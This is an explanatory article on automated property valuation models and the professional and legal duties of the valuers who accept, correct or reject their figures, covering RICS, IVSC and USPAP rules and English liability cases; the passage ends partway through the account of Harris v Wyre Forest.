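# Human override and professional responsibility for automated valuations

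## Automated valuation models and the professionals who answer for values

An automated valuation model (AVM) is software that uses data to estimate a property's value at a specified date, without a valuer's judgement. Mortgage lenders use AVMs to approve loans, tax authorities use them to value property across whole cities, and homeowners see their estimates on property websites. A valuer (called an appraiser in the United States) is a person licensed, certified or registered to value property. Under professional standards, an AVM's figure counts as a valuation only after a valuer has applied judgement to it, even if the valuer would have reached the same figure independently. The valuer then answers for the result. A problem arises when the valuer may overrule the software but has strong practical reasons to accept its figure.

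Lenders, fund managers, tax authorities, auditors, central banks and consumers are among those who depend on these figures, according to *Automated valuation models (AVMs)* (2022), a paper from RICS, the London-based professional body for surveyors. Suppose a bank lends 270,000 on a house that a model values at 300,000 but that would sell for only 250,000. If the borrower defaults, the bank recovers at least 20,000 less than it lent. A borrower who keeps paying still owes more than the house is worth (negative equity) and will struggle to move or refinance. If a valuation is too low instead, the lender offers a smaller loan and the buyer may be unable to pay the agreed price, as the conveyancing firm SAM Conveyancing explains in *What is a Mortgage Valuation?*. Investors in a property fund buy and sell units at prices that depend on the buildings' values, so an error moves money between those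 who join and those who leave. If a tax authority overvalues one street relative to the next, households on the overvalued street pay part of their neighbours' share of the tax.

### How a model arrives at a figure

Automated valuation models use records of past sales, joined to each home's location, type, floor area, age and number of bedrooms. In many countries sale price data is unavailable or poor, so suppliers use asking prices instead.

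One way to get an estimate from the file is to imitate what valuers do. The software picks recent sales of similar nearby homes, called comparables, and adjusts their prices. In an invented example, a neighbouring house sold for 285,000 some months ago. Local prices have since risen 2%, which brings the figure to 290,700. The house being valued is five square metres larger, so at 2,000 per square metre the figure rises to 300,700. Two more sales, adjusted the same way, come to 296,000 and 303,300. The average of the three is 300,000.

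The other classic method is hedonic regression, which treats a home as a bundle of characteristics, each with its own price:

value = b₀ + b₁ × floor area + b₂ × bedrooms + b₃ × age + … + error

The supplier estimates the coefficients (the b's) from thousands of past sales, usually by minimizing the squared errors, and then puts a new home's characteristics into the equation. Firms that test AVMs told RICS that at most four or five characteristics largely determine the valuation, though which ones varies by market.

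Current products often replace the simple equation with machine learning. The US property website Zillow uses a neural network for its "Zestimate". *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (Geerts, Reusens and colleagues, 2025) says that gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision rules, remain the standard choice for tabular housing data. In its *European Standards for Statistical Valuation Methods for Residential Properties* (2022), the European AVM Alliance, whose members sell models, would keep the plain term "AVM" for models that select comparables afresh for each home, but most other people use the term more loosely.

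### What a confidence score means

A model output is the figure an AVM produces, together with any range or confidence score. The score is the supplier's statement of how close the figure is likely to be to the true price. It is usually based on the forecast standard deviation (FSD), which is the expected spread of actual sale prices around the estimate, as a percentage. In *Metrics Matter* (2005), Gordon, who then directed collateral modelling at the US mortgage buyer Freddie Mac, gave the rule of thumb that about 68% of sale prices fall within one FSD of the estimate and 95% within two.

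For an estimate of 300,000 with an FSD of 8%, one FSD is 24,000. About two thirds of prices should therefore fall between 276,000 and 324,000, and nearly all between 252,000 and 348,000. If errors are symmetrical, about one in six prices should fall below 276,000, which is the kind of error that concerns a lender.

Suppliers express the same uncertainty in very different ways. Three of them might label a single property "92", "B" and "High", according to Dohnert (2025), in *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs*. The 8% example shows how misleading this can get:

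- The US supplier HouseCanary subtracts the FSD from one, as it explains in *When generating an automated valuation for a property, how are Confidence Scores*, so its score would be 92.
- Freddie Mac's model, as Gordon described it, rated anything with an FSD of 13% or less as "high".
- A Dutch guidance document, *Handreiking voor het beoordelen en beschrijven van de kwaliteit van taxatiemodellen* (2020), set out a seven-point scale based mainly on the share of estimates within 10% of the price. If errors follow a bell curve, an FSD of 8% puts about 79% of them there, which earns a 2 out of 7.

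An estimate can therefore be a 92, a "high" and a 2 without any change in its reliability.

The US mortgage industry now has a common scale for confidence in automated valuations. As Chrisman Commentary (2026) explains it, the Common Confidence Score defined by MISMO, the industry's standards organisation, is the probability that an estimate lies within 10% of true market value. The example would score about 79%. MISMO finalised the standard in April 2026 and named six suppliers that had implemented it (MISMO, 2026). The shared scale makes scores easier to compare but does not change each model's data or mathematics, as the Appraisal Institute noted in *MISMO's AVM Confidence Score + Upcoming Rent Control Webinar* (2026).

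Lenders also depend on suppliers to calculate the forecast standard deviation (FSD) properly. Isakson, Ecker and Kennedy (2020), in *Principles for Calculating AVM Performance Metrics*, analysed 5.3 million housing sales and found fundamental shortcomings in how suppliers calculated these metrics, particularly the FSD. To test the FSD themselves, lenders can follow Gordon's recommendation to run the model on sales too recent to appear in public records and check whether about 68% of the prices fall within one FSD of the model's estimates.

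### How accurate current models are

Zillow publishes unusually detailed error figures for its Zestimate. In July 2025 the median error was 1.83% for homes on the market and 7.01% for homes off it, meaning that half of the errors were larger. By August 2026 the figures were 1.78% and 7.20%, according to the estate agent Firks in *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*. The error is smaller for listed homes because the model can use the listing, which contains signals about the eventual price. The off-market figure is therefore the better guide to what a model can do from records alone, and it varies considerably by place. In Zillow's 2025 tables the median off-market error was 4.27% in Las Vegas and 11.37% in Pittsburgh. In New Zealand's smaller areas it reached 14% on one site in November 2025, according to Hamilton-Chadwick (2025).

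If Zillow's off-market errors followed a bell curve with a median absolute error of 7%, about one in twenty would exceed 20%. In the 2025 data, about one in six did. Part of the excess comes from pooling homes that are easy to value with homes that are hard to value, so it does not prove that any particular home's forecast standard deviation (FSD) is wrong. But it is a reason to distrust bell-curve estimates of how often large errors occur.

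Lenders deal with this by limiting where they use the models. The 11 lenders that PwC (2026) surveyed, out of the UK's 20 largest mortgage lenders, reported using an AVM for 23% of new owner-occupied loans, up from 11% in 2022, and for 43% of remortgages. The corresponding shares for buy-to-let were 3% and 9%. These lenders typically screen out unusual properties, then cap the loan-to-value ratio (the loan divided by the property's value) according to the model's confidence. A lower ratio makes it less likely that the loan exceeds the home's value. If the estimate is 300,000, the FSD is 8% and errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the home is worth less than the loan is under 1% for a loan of 240,000 and about 27% for a loan of 285,000. Remortgages usually have lower ratios, which helps explain why lenders accept models more readily for them, even though a home that is not for sale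 has no current listing to inform the estimate.

### What the data leave out

A confidence score reflects how well the model does on homes with similar records, so it can't account for facts missing from those records. The most important of these is usually interior condition, which many models assume is average, so a new kitchen and a collapsed ceiling produce the same estimate. Models can also miss unrecorded works. Zillow's figure leaves out additions and remodels that nobody has reported, and Hamilton-Chadwick notes that New Zealand's online tools miss an extra bedroom until the council updates its records. Legal defects, such as a disputed right of way or an extension built without consent, seldom appear in a sales file. After the Grenfell Tower fire in London, the value of some British flats came to depend on a certificate for the external walls, and RICS reported in 2022 that the datasets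 behind AVMs did not contain it.

Photographs and newer AI tools have narrowed part of this gap. In *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features*, Hossain, Das and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to extract facts about location and surroundings from listing descriptions, and a vision-language model to sort photographs into groups such as indoor, outdoor and floor plan. Adding both to structured data made price predictions more accurate. Commercial suppliers are adopting similar tools. National Mortgage News' *AI disruption, UAD 3.6 rules bring upgrades to appraisal tech* (2026) describes how the valuation company Clear Capital bought the image-recognition firm Restb.ai, and how another firm, ProxyPics, extracts data from property images and fills in a standard report automatically. Those accounts come from the vendors and include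 no error rates.

How much this helps depends on who took the pictures. Sellers choose flattering photographs for listings, and a home that has not been on the market for fifteen years may have none. Someone then has to go inside with a camera, and the pictures still won't show damp behind a wardrobe or a flaw in the title. Graham and Xiong (2026), in *A New Frontier of Valuation*, judged that access to data, along with social and governance factors, limits automation more than the technology does. They were writing about commercial property, but the same seems true of assessing the interior condition of houses.

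General-purpose language models may also understate their uncertainty. Geerts and colleagues gave three of them details of homes in the United States, Belgium, Spain and China and asked for price ranges that should contain the true price 90% of the time. The point estimates were usable, but the ranges were consistently too narrow. The models were versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini, which are well behind those of late 2026, so the result may not hold for newer systems but is worth testing for.

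### Who licenses valuers and who writes the standards

RICS sets valuation standards for its members and also regulates them. In countries where registration is mandatory, eligible members who carry out valuation work must, with some exceptions, join its valuer register, and RICS can discipline those who don't. Its standards, known as the Red Book, incorporate the International Valuation Standards. These are set by the International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC), whose members are organisations operating in 137 countries and which does not license valuers. In *Navigating the Rise of AI in Valuation* (2025), the IVSC's technology group took the view that AI can support valuers but cannot replace them.

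In the United States, the Appraisal Standards Board, part of the non-profit Appraisal Foundation, writes the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice, while the states license and certify appraisers. In the Netherlands, the Nederlands Register Vastgoed Taxateurs (NRVT) registers property valuers and sets binding rules for them. All these arrangements place professional duties on people. MISMO and the European AVM Alliance set technical standards for models, but neither can remove a valuer from a register.

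### Three ways to override, and default acceptance

A valuer using a model's output has to decide whether the figure is good enough to rely on for the purpose at hand. If it isn't, the valuer can override it by changing an input, replacing the figure, or rejecting the output and requiring another method, each of which demands different things of the valuer.

A valuer needs a factual basis to change an input. If the records show 85 square metres and the house has 100, the valuer corrects the area, and the model calculates a new value and a new score. Zillow allows only this kind of override. Owners can correct the facts about their home, but nobody can alter the Zestimate by hand.

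Replacing an automated figure requires an opinion of value. A valuer who knows that a property has damp may change 300,000 to 270,000, and the supplier's confidence score then no longer describes the figure in the report. The European AVM Alliance objects that such changes remove the objectivity of the automated process and may introduce bias. Suppliers have an obvious interest in that view, but it has some merit, because a client can pressure a person who is able to change the figure.

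A valuer needs only a good reason for doubt to reject the model's output, but rejection is the most expensive override because it usually requires a full valuation, in which a valuer investigates the property and normally inspects it. The borrower has to wait while this is done. Rejection is the only override available in the Dutch hybrid valuation, where the valuer can approve or reject the model's output but cannot adjust it.

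Accepting the figure is a professional act too. The 2025 Red Book, as quoted in RICS's *AI or Automated Valuation Model* (2025), tells valuers to be alert to the implications of "either accepting or manually modifying an AVM output". In daily work, though, acceptance is often the default, meaning that the model output stands unless someone overrides it. Default acceptance is a working practice, whereas automation bias is a person's tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. An office can make acceptance the default even for careful valuers, for example by requiring a written justification to override a figure but only one click to accept it.

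Hometrack's *The most performant digital valuation service in the UK*, a supplier's own page, describes a lending process in which software can approve an application by itself. If the AVM's estimate raises doubts about the property's value, a surveyor values it and an underwriter reviews the report before anyone refuses the loan. Hometrack expects that software will soon be able to refuse applications with as much confidence as it approves them. For now, this process protects applicants from mistaken refusals, but it also makes people more likely to check estimates that are too low than ones that are too high. An estimate that is 15% too low may well lead to a surveyor's valuation, whereas one that is 15% too high may never be reviewed by a person if it meets the lender's rules.

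Even when a valuer signs, a high volume of valuations can have much the same effect. RICS questioned how a single professional who signs off many valuations in a short time could exercise due diligence over each one.

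## When a model output becomes a professional valuation

Under the IVSC's International Valuation Standards that took effect on 31 January 2025, a model is an automated valuation model (AVM) only if no valuer applies professional judgement to it, either by assessing and selecting its inputs or by reviewing its output. The same program can therefore be an AVM in one job and an ordinary valuation model in the next. If a lender gets a figure for a terraced house and lends on it without involving a valuer, the program is an AVM. If a valuer checks the floor area, looks at the sales the program chose and concludes that the figure is sound, the valuer has used a valuation model, a category that also includes spreadsheets. Most people, including American standard-setters, call the program an AVM in both cases.

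The definition matters because of a rule in IVS 105, the chapter on valuation models. No model can produce a compliant valuation unless the valuer applies professional judgement, and the IVSC gives the AVM as its example of one that can't. The chapter also lists four qualities of an appropriate model:

- Accuracy: the model is free from error and works in a way that fits the purpose of the valuation.
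- Completeness: it covers the features of the property that determine its value.
- Timeliness: it reflects the market on the valuation date.
- Transparency: the people who prepare and rely on it understand how it works and where its limits lie.

Most residential AVMs fall short on completeness because they usually assume that a home's interior is in average condition. Timeliness depends on when the supplier last updated the data. If local prices have fallen 3% since then, an estimate of 300,000 is about 9,000 too high before counting any other error. A valuer can often correct for these gaps by inspecting the home or adjusting for the fall in prices, and much of the judgement valuers apply to a model's output in practice consists of such corrections.

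The IVSC sets no minimum depth for the valuer's review. It describes professional judgement as the use of knowledge, experience and critical reasoning to reach an informed decision, so a glance at the model output would not qualify. But the client may receive the same report whether the valuer glanced at the output or considered it carefully. The valuer must also meet the rest of the standards, including those on the agreed scope of work, the basis of value, the inputs and the documentation. A missing record in any of these areas is easier to detect than a cursory review.

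RICS applies the same rule to its members. Under PS 1 of the 2025 Red Book, which governs members who give written valuations, an AVM output without professional judgement does not comply. A firm may supply raw outputs to a lender, but it can't present them as Red Book valuations.

### The American reliance test

American appraisers work under the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP). The Virginia Real Estate Appraiser Board's *Real Estate Appraiser Board Rules and Regulations* cite the federal statute, 12 USC 3339, that requires appraisals to follow generally accepted standards as evidenced by USPAP. The statute covers transactions that federal financial regulators oversee, but states also enforce USPAP through their licensing laws. The Appraisal Standards Board issues advisory opinions that explain how it thinks USPAP applies, but these create no new rules.

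The board dealt with AVMs in Advisory Opinion 18, of 1998. An AVM's output is not in itself an appraisal, on the board's view, but an appraiser may use it in one after considering five questions:

1. Does the appraiser have a basic understanding of how the AVM works?
2. Can the appraiser use it properly?
3. Do the AVM and its data suit the intended use of the appraisal?
4. Is the output credible?
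5. Is the output reliable enough for this assignment?

The first two questions are about the appraiser, and an appraiser who has used the same product for years can answer them quickly. The others must be answered again for each property and client. "Credible" in USPAP means worthy of belief, and how much support a figure needs depends on its intended use. An estimate of 300,000 with a forecast standard deviation of 8% may be ample for a lender considering a loan of 120,000, because the loan would exceed the home's value only if the home were worth less than 40% of the estimate. The same estimate is a weak basis for dividing a home between two divorcing owners, since an error of 8% would shift 12,000 from one to the other.

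The board left the decision to the appraiser "regardless of the AVM's overall test performance". This makes statistical sense, because a low average error can hide large errors for one type of home. Suppose a supplier tests its model on 10,000 sales in a county, of which 200 are loft conversions, and the model overvalues every loft by 15%. The lofts add only 0.3 percentage points to the average error, so the problem barely shows in the supplier's published figures. An appraiser valuing a loft needs to know how accurate the model is for lofts. Test results can help an appraiser decide which product to consider, but they can't establish whether its valuation of a particular home is right.

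A companion opinion, Advisory Opinion 37, covered computer-assisted valuation tools more generally, including software that estimates a single input to the appraisal, such as how much buyers in a neighbourhood pay for an extra bathroom. The appraiser has to judge that estimate too. A wrong adjustment can do as much damage as a wrong value, and may be harder to notice because the final figure still looks like the appraiser's own work.

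### Advisory Opinion 41

The two kinds of tool have since become harder to tell apart, because one product may now choose the comparables, propose the adjustments, estimate the value and draft the explanation. In January 2026 the board published a draft of Advisory Opinion 41, on the use of technology in appraisals and appraisal reviews. TALCB, the Texas appraiser regulator, said the draft covered artificial intelligence, machine learning systems, regression software and AVMs. The board issued a second draft on 12 March, closed comments on 13 April and scheduled a public discussion for 23 April.

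According to *Why Advisory Opinion 41 Matters to Real Estate Appraisers* (Hogan, June 2026), the board then adopted the opinion and retired Advisory Opinions 18 and 37. Hogan gives no effective date. The Appraisal Foundation's web page *Discussion and Exposure Drafts*, which included news as late as 19 November 2026, still had the March draft and did not mention adoption. The drafts indicate what the board intended, but the final wording may differ.

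In Hogan's account, the adopted opinion extends the old principle to newer tools. A tool cannot comply with USPAP, so the duty to comply stays with the appraiser, who must evaluate the output and treat it as an input to the appraisal, never as its conclusion. Duties of confidentiality and record keeping still apply when an appraiser enters assignment data into a supplier's cloud service. Hogan is chief appraiser at Valligent, which is linked to the AVM supplier Veros, and he presents the opinion as an endorsement of the Veros approach. This is a reason to discount his enthusiasm, but less of a reason to doubt his summary of the duties, because they restrict how appraisers may use his company's products.

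With the change, appraisers lose five specific questions that were easy to work through. The drafts of the new opinion took a principles-based approach instead. But the questions only spelled out what USPAP already required on competence and credibility, and those requirements remain, so an appraiser who still works through the questions is unlikely to make a serious mistake.

### When a client requires or forbids a tool

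An appraiser who decides not to rely on a model has to be able to act on that decision, but the client may have its own requirements about which tools are used. A lender might insist on a particular AVM because it has already paid for the licence. Another might prohibit AI tools because it worries about its borrowers' data. Under USPAP's Scope of Work Rule, the appraiser determines what research and analysis the assignment needs. The appraiser may accept conditions from the client, but not ones that limit the work so much that the results are no longer credible for their intended use.

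A ban on a tool seldom makes it hard to value a single home, since appraisers did that for decades without software. It could matter when a bank wants values for 4,000 homes in ten days. If no other credible method fits the deadline, the appraiser has to negotiate more time or a smaller job, or decline the work.

A client, such as a lender, that requires a tool presents a harder problem, and the appraiser's response depends on the requirement. If the lender only wants the appraiser to run its AVM, the appraiser can do so and, if the output is unconvincing, explain in the report why they gave it no weight. If the lender wants the output to determine the value, the appraiser may agree only after independently finding the output credible. Otherwise, the lender must drop the condition or the appraiser must withdraw.

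Sometimes the appraiser lacks information, for instance when a client orders an appraisal from records alone and rules out an inspection. USPAP then allows an extraordinary assumption, which is an assumption about an uncertain fact that could change the value if false. The appraiser might assume that the interior is in average condition, state this prominently in the report, and warn that it may have affected the result. The assumption is acceptable only if the result is still credible, so it would be hard to defend if the latest aerial photograph showed that the roof had collapsed.

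An appraiser may also be unfamiliar with the required product. USPAP's Competency Rule permits the appraiser to take the assignment after telling the client about this unfamiliarity, provided the appraiser then learns what is necessary and describes in the report how they did so. An appraiser who can't become competent in time must decline or withdraw.

### Running a model without giving an opinion

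A client may want only the number. Advisory Opinion 18 recognises that an appraiser can act solely as the operator of an AVM, entering the property's details and passing on the output without forming a view of it. The operator gives no opinion of value, so there is no appraisal and no appraiser's certification to sign. The operator must not let the client think the output is an appraisal. A figure with no explanation on an appraiser's letterhead, above a licence number, could easily mislead a borrower or a judge.

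It is easy to slip out of this role. USPAP defines an appraisal as an opinion of value, which may be an amount, a range, or a relationship to a benchmark, such as "not less than" the sum a lender needs as security. Suppose the operator gives a loan officer an estimate of 300,000 and the officer asks whether it looks right. If the operator is an appraiser and replies that the home is worth at least that much, that reply is an appraisal and carries all the duties of one.

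Changes to inputs are less clear-cut. Correcting a mistyped postcode involves no judgement about value, but an operator who removes two comparable sales because they seem too cheap has started to shape the result and should probably treat the work as an appraisal. This boundary comes from USPAP's own definition of an appraisal, so it still applies after the retirement of Advisory Opinion 18.

### The written decision that RICS requires

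American appraisers have to decide whether to rely on a model's output, and RICS members now also have to record that decision. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the recording requirement. This professional standard has bound RICS members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. It covers all surveying work and has no separate rules for valuation.

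The RICS standard on AI may not cover every AVM. It uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. A neural network that predicts house prices clearly meets this definition. A regression equation is more debatable because, although its coefficients come from data, the software only multiplies and adds once the supplier has fixed them. The American board explicitly included regression software in the scope of its new opinion, but RICS did not do so in its standard. A firm gains little by arguing that its AVM falls outside the standard, because the Red Book requires professional judgement over the output anyway.

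The duties apply when an AI output has a material impact on the service, which depends on whether and how the output can influence the work. The standard's examples include a document summary that a surveyor relies on in a report, and software that composes a significant part of an opinion. A model's estimate of the value is at least as influential as either. An estimate that a valuer looks at only after settling on a figure is arguably immaterial, unless it leads the valuer to reconsider the figure.

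A member or firm that finds a material impact must record the finding and the reasons. The standard does not require a record when they find the impact immaterial, so a firm that wrongly reaches that conclusion about its AVM may have nothing on file that would reveal the mistake.

Before anyone values a property, the firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the task, considering the alternatives, the risks of error and bias, and their consequences. A standing policy is enough if the firm reviews it periodically. The firm also keeps a register of each system, its purpose, the date of first use and the date of the next review. A separate register covers risks such as erroneous outputs and gaps in the firm's knowledge of the training data. The staff who decide on AI use must update this risk register at least quarterly.

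Before buying a system, the firm must send the supplier written questions. They cover, among other things, the accuracy, relevance and diversity of the training data, any known gaps in it, and how much liability the supplier accepts. If the supplier declines to answer, the firm may still buy the system, but it must identify the risks that the missing information creates and record them in the risk register.

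Then comes the individual output. Section 4.2 requires the member or firm to decide whether it is reliable, using knowledge, skills, experience and professional scepticism, and to put the decision in writing. The document must contain:

- any relevant assumptions
- the main concerns about reliability, including concerns about the underlying data
- the reason for each concern
- whether anything could reduce it
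- the effect of the concerns on the output's overall reliability, with a conclusion on whether the output can reasonably be used for its intended purpose.

An appropriately qualified surveyor must prepare the written decision or supervise its preparation. The decision must name that surveyor, who accepts responsibility for the use of the output. A junior colleague or another program could produce the draft, but the firm cannot name its "valuation team" or the software supplier in the surveyor's place. For automated or high-volume work, RICS generally accepts random dip samples instead of a written decision on every output.

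RICS sets no limit on acceptable error, such as a maximum forecast standard deviation or a minimum confidence score. Two competent surveyors could reach opposite conclusions about the same estimate and both comply, if each explained the concerns properly. This flexibility suits a standard that also has to cover building defects and construction costs, but it also means a surveyor can make a weak decision look complete by pasting the same assumptions and concerns into every file.

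A surveyor who concludes that an output can't reasonably be used must tell the client in writing and give the reasons or a summary of them. If the client is a lender that supplied the model, it learns where the model fails. But rejecting an output takes more writing than accepting one, because the surveyor must send this letter in addition to the document required in either case.

This scheme does not fully fit tools that a client imposes. The duty to question the supplier arises when a firm procures a system, and a firm that receives a figure from the lender's own AVM has arguably procured nothing. The duty to judge reliability still applies, because it covers the output of any AI system that the firm uses with material effect. The valuer may therefore have to judge a model whose supplier the firm has never questioned. A client who does not want the firm to use AI can check the firm's terms,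 which must explain how to contest its use and how, "if at all", to opt out.

### How much of the tool a valuer must understand

Appraisers can hardly answer for a tool they know nothing about, but few could explain a neural network. In Advisory Opinion 18, the board did not require appraisers to know the algorithm or its formulas, but it said they should be able to describe the overall process and verify that the results consistently reflected the local market.

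The National Association of Realtors (NAR, 2026) found the first draft of Advisory Opinion 41 helpful in general but objected that appraisers cannot realistically audit their tools. The objection has merit, because suppliers guard their methods as trade secrets and an appraiser with a week's orders to complete has neither the data nor the time to test a model properly.

The board's redraft in March largely accepted the Realtors' point. On 1 April the National Association of Appraisers (NAA, 2026) told the board that it still supported the opinion's overall intent. In its newsletter that month, the association explained that competency had become a functional standard instead of an engineering one, and that an appraiser need not reverse engineer a tool's internal processes (NAA, 2026). It added that operational questions remained open. In May, NAR (2026) praised the draft's added clarity.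 Hogan reads the adopted opinion in much the same way. He writes that appraisers need not be software engineers, but must understand the underlying method well enough to know whether the results are credible.

Suppose an appraiser runs a functional check on 20 local homes using Gordon's test, which relies on sales too recent to be in the model's data. The supplier claims a forecast standard deviation of 8%. If that is correct and errors follow a bell curve, about 14 of the 20 prices should fall within 8% of the estimates. If the true figure is 10%, about 12 should. A difference of two homes could easily be due to chance, so the appraiser cannot tell an accurate confidence score from a moderately inflated one.

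The same 20 sales are much better at revealing a consistent bias in one direction. If an unbiased model has a typical error of 8%, its average error across 20 homes should lie within about 3.6% of zero in 19 cases out of 20. If the model's estimates average 7% above the sale prices, the appraiser has good grounds to distrust it in that neighbourhood, even without knowing anything about its code. Local overvaluation is also the fault that hurts a lender most. On this evidence, the redraft sensibly leaves the calibration of confidence scores to people with data on thousands of sales, though someone still has to do that work.

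RICS splits the task between the individual and the firm. Members who use AI need a basic understanding of the types of system, how they work and fail, their limitations, and the risks of error, bias and data use. The firm makes the detailed inquiries of suppliers and, on request, must be able to tell clients in writing what type of system it used and the basics of how it works. A large firm with a technology department can manage this, but a sole practitioner has to do both jobs, and a large AVM supplier may see little reason to answer one valuer's questionnaire.

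### One flat under both sets of rules

Suppose a valuer inspects a two-bedroom flat for a mortgage lender. The firm's model estimates its value at 300,000, using records that give a floor area of 70 square metres. The valuer measures 64, enters the correct area, and gets a new estimate of 282,000. Three recent sales in the same street, adjusted for their differences from the flat, come to 279,000, 281,000 and 286,000, an average of 282,000. The building's manager then mentions a roof repair, agreed since those sales, that will cost the owner of each flat 12,000. The valuer judges that a buyer would deduct the whole sum and reports a value of 270,000.

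Under the RICS rules, the firm should already have recorded that the model has a material impact, entered it in the register, assessed its risks and told the lender in writing when and why it would use AI. If the valuer wants to upload interior photographs to an AI tool that rates condition, and the photographs reveal private information about the occupier, the firm must first get express written consent from the people affected. It must also take reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the upload carries no unacceptable risk.

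The written decision on the model's output might then read, in summary:

- Assumptions: the lease contains no unusual terms, and the interior is in average condition, as the inspection suggested.
- Concerns: the recorded floor area was wrong, and the model's data omit the roof repair.
- Reasons: each square metre changes the estimate by about 3,000, and the owners agreed to the repair after the latest sales in the data.
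- Remedies: the valuer has measured the flat and rerun the model, and can deduct the cost of the repair separately.
- Conclusion: the estimate of 300,000 can't reasonably be used. The estimate of 282,000 can be used as evidence of the flat's value before the repair, alongside the three sales.

The named surveyor accepts responsibility for using the 282,000 in this way. Read literally, the standard also requires the firm to tell the lender in writing that the original 300,000 was unusable, even though the valuer corrected the problem within minutes. A short paragraph in the valuation report seems enough. The 270,000 valuation that the lender uses must then comply with the Red Book.

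An American appraiser valuing the same flat, there called a condominium unit, would make similar judgements but keep different records. The appraiser must understand the model well enough to see why a wrong area matters, be satisfied that its data suit a mortgage appraisal, and decide how much weight to give the 282,000 beside the three sales. USPAP requires a workfile rather than a separate reliability statement with fixed contents. The workfile must exist before the report is issued and must contain the information that supports the conclusions, or say where to find it. For this flat, that information includes both model outputs, the measurements, the comparable sales, a note of the conversation about the roof and the reasoning behind the deduction.

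The American report describes the work done and includes the appraiser's signed certification. The appraiser must keep the workfile for at least five years, or for two years after the end of any court case in which they testified, whichever is later. A state investigator has to work out from the report and workfile why the appraiser trusted the corrected estimate, whereas a RICS investigator can ask for the document that records the reason.

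The records matter even more when the valuer changes nothing. If the flat had measured 70 square metres, the roof had been sound and the three sales had averaged 300,000, the valuer could properly have reported the model's figure unchanged. The RICS file would record the surveyor's concerns and why they did not matter. The American workfile would contain the measurements and the sales. An appraiser whose workfile held only a printout from the model would struggle to show that they had carried out an appraisal.

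## Why a named person remains liable

A valuer who accepts a bad model output may face a disciplinary case, a claim for damages, or both. Professional bodies say that valuers cannot delegate their responsibility to a junior or a program. English law also has a stricter doctrine, the non-delegable duty, which can make people liable for harm they took every reasonable step to prevent. Writers on AI and the professions often confuse these ideas, although they lead to different answers when the model was wrong and the valuer was careful.

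A professional body disciplines members for breaking its rules, whether or not anyone has lost money. A RICS member who presents a raw AVM output as a Red Book valuation has broken the rules even if the home later sells for exactly that figure. RICS can reprimand, fine or expel the member, but a client who wants compensation generally has to sue.

A claimant usually has to prove negligence, which means showing that the valuer owed them a duty of care, worked less carefully than a competent valuer would have, and caused a loss as a result. A valuer who checked an output properly and missed an error that no competent valuer would have found is not negligent, even if the figure was badly wrong. Breaking a RICS rule does not prove negligence, but it helps the claimant, because judges look to professional guidance when they decide what competent practice is. The law firm Mishcon de Reya expects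 the RICS standard on AI to shape how courts assess such claims (*AI and liability*, 2026).

The UK Supreme Court set out the law on non-delegable duties in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. An independent contractor had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard, and an education authority is not ordinarily liable for a contractor's negligence. The court held that the authority would be liable if they had been negligent, because it had assumed a duty to ensure that whoever ran the lesson did so carefully, and it kept that duty even when it delegated the work.

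Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, warned that such duties must remain exceptional, since the law of negligence otherwise depends on fault. He looked for these features:

- The claimant is especially vulnerable or dependent, like a child, a patient or a prisoner.
- An existing relationship places the claimant in the defendant's custody or care.
- The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs its obligations.
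- The defendant has delegated part of its duty to someone else, along with the control over the claimant that goes with it.
- That other person has been negligent in the very task the defendant delegated.

The doctrine is unlikely to cover mortgage valuations because a home buyer, though they may depend heavily on a valuer, is not in the valuer's custody. Contract law gives a lender similar protection. A firm that contracts to do work carefully normally promises that whoever does the work will take care, so the lender can sue the firm if a subcontractor is careless. But the firm does not promise that the valuation will be correct.

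### Why using software counts as the valuer's own act

Very few claims about AI have reached the English courts. The best guide so far is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published in July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it for the UKJT, an industry-led group that promotes English law for technology business. The statement does not bind judges, though lawyers expect it to influence them.

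An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence, meaning the employer pays for a wrong the employee committed. The UKJT concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong. A court can only examine what people did with the system. In a valuation, somebody chose the model, entered the facts, decided whether to believe the output and signed the report. If the valuer did these things carelessly, the negligence is the valuer's own, much as it would be if the valuer had relied on a damp meter without learning to read it.

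Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) summarises the UKJT's list of possible failings, which includes poor due diligence on the system, ignorance of its limitations, too little testing and inadequate human oversight. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, who sat on the expert group that advised the drafters, adds the use of an unsuitable model.

Avoiding software is not a complete defence either. The UKJT thinks a professional could be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have, and gives the example of a radiologist who does not use an affordable system that is highly effective at finding tumours. A valuer who reports 345,000 for an ordinary terraced house, when an affordable model would have given 300,000 and prompted a second look, may one day face the same argument.

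Hospitals are more exposed to liability for faulty automated tools than valuers are. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* explains that an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool it bought from someone else, even if the trust took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust would then have to pursue the developer for a share of the damages. A careful valuer who relies on a model with an undetectable fault should not have to pay any damages.

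### What a valuer owes to the buyer

The lender is usually the valuer's client, but the buyer often pays for the valuation and trusts it. *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)*, the leading case on what the valuer owes the buyer, reached the House of Lords in 1989. Mrs Smith had paid her building society £36.89 for an inspection. She read the valuer's report, which said no essential repairs were needed, and bought a house in Norwich for £18,000. Eighteen months later, bricks from the chimneys fell through the roof. The valuer had noticed that someone had removed the first-floor chimney breasts, but he had not checked whether anything still supported the chimneys above. Mrs Smith won £4,379.97, including interest.

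The Law Lords heard the case together with *Harris v Wyre Forest District Council*, in which the council was the lender and employed the valuer, Mr Lee. Mr and Mrs Harris never saw his report. They inferred from the council's offer to lend £8,505 that the house was worth at least that much and had no serious defects, and they paid £9,000 for it. Three years later one builder quoted £13,000 to make it safe, and another refused to tender for the work.

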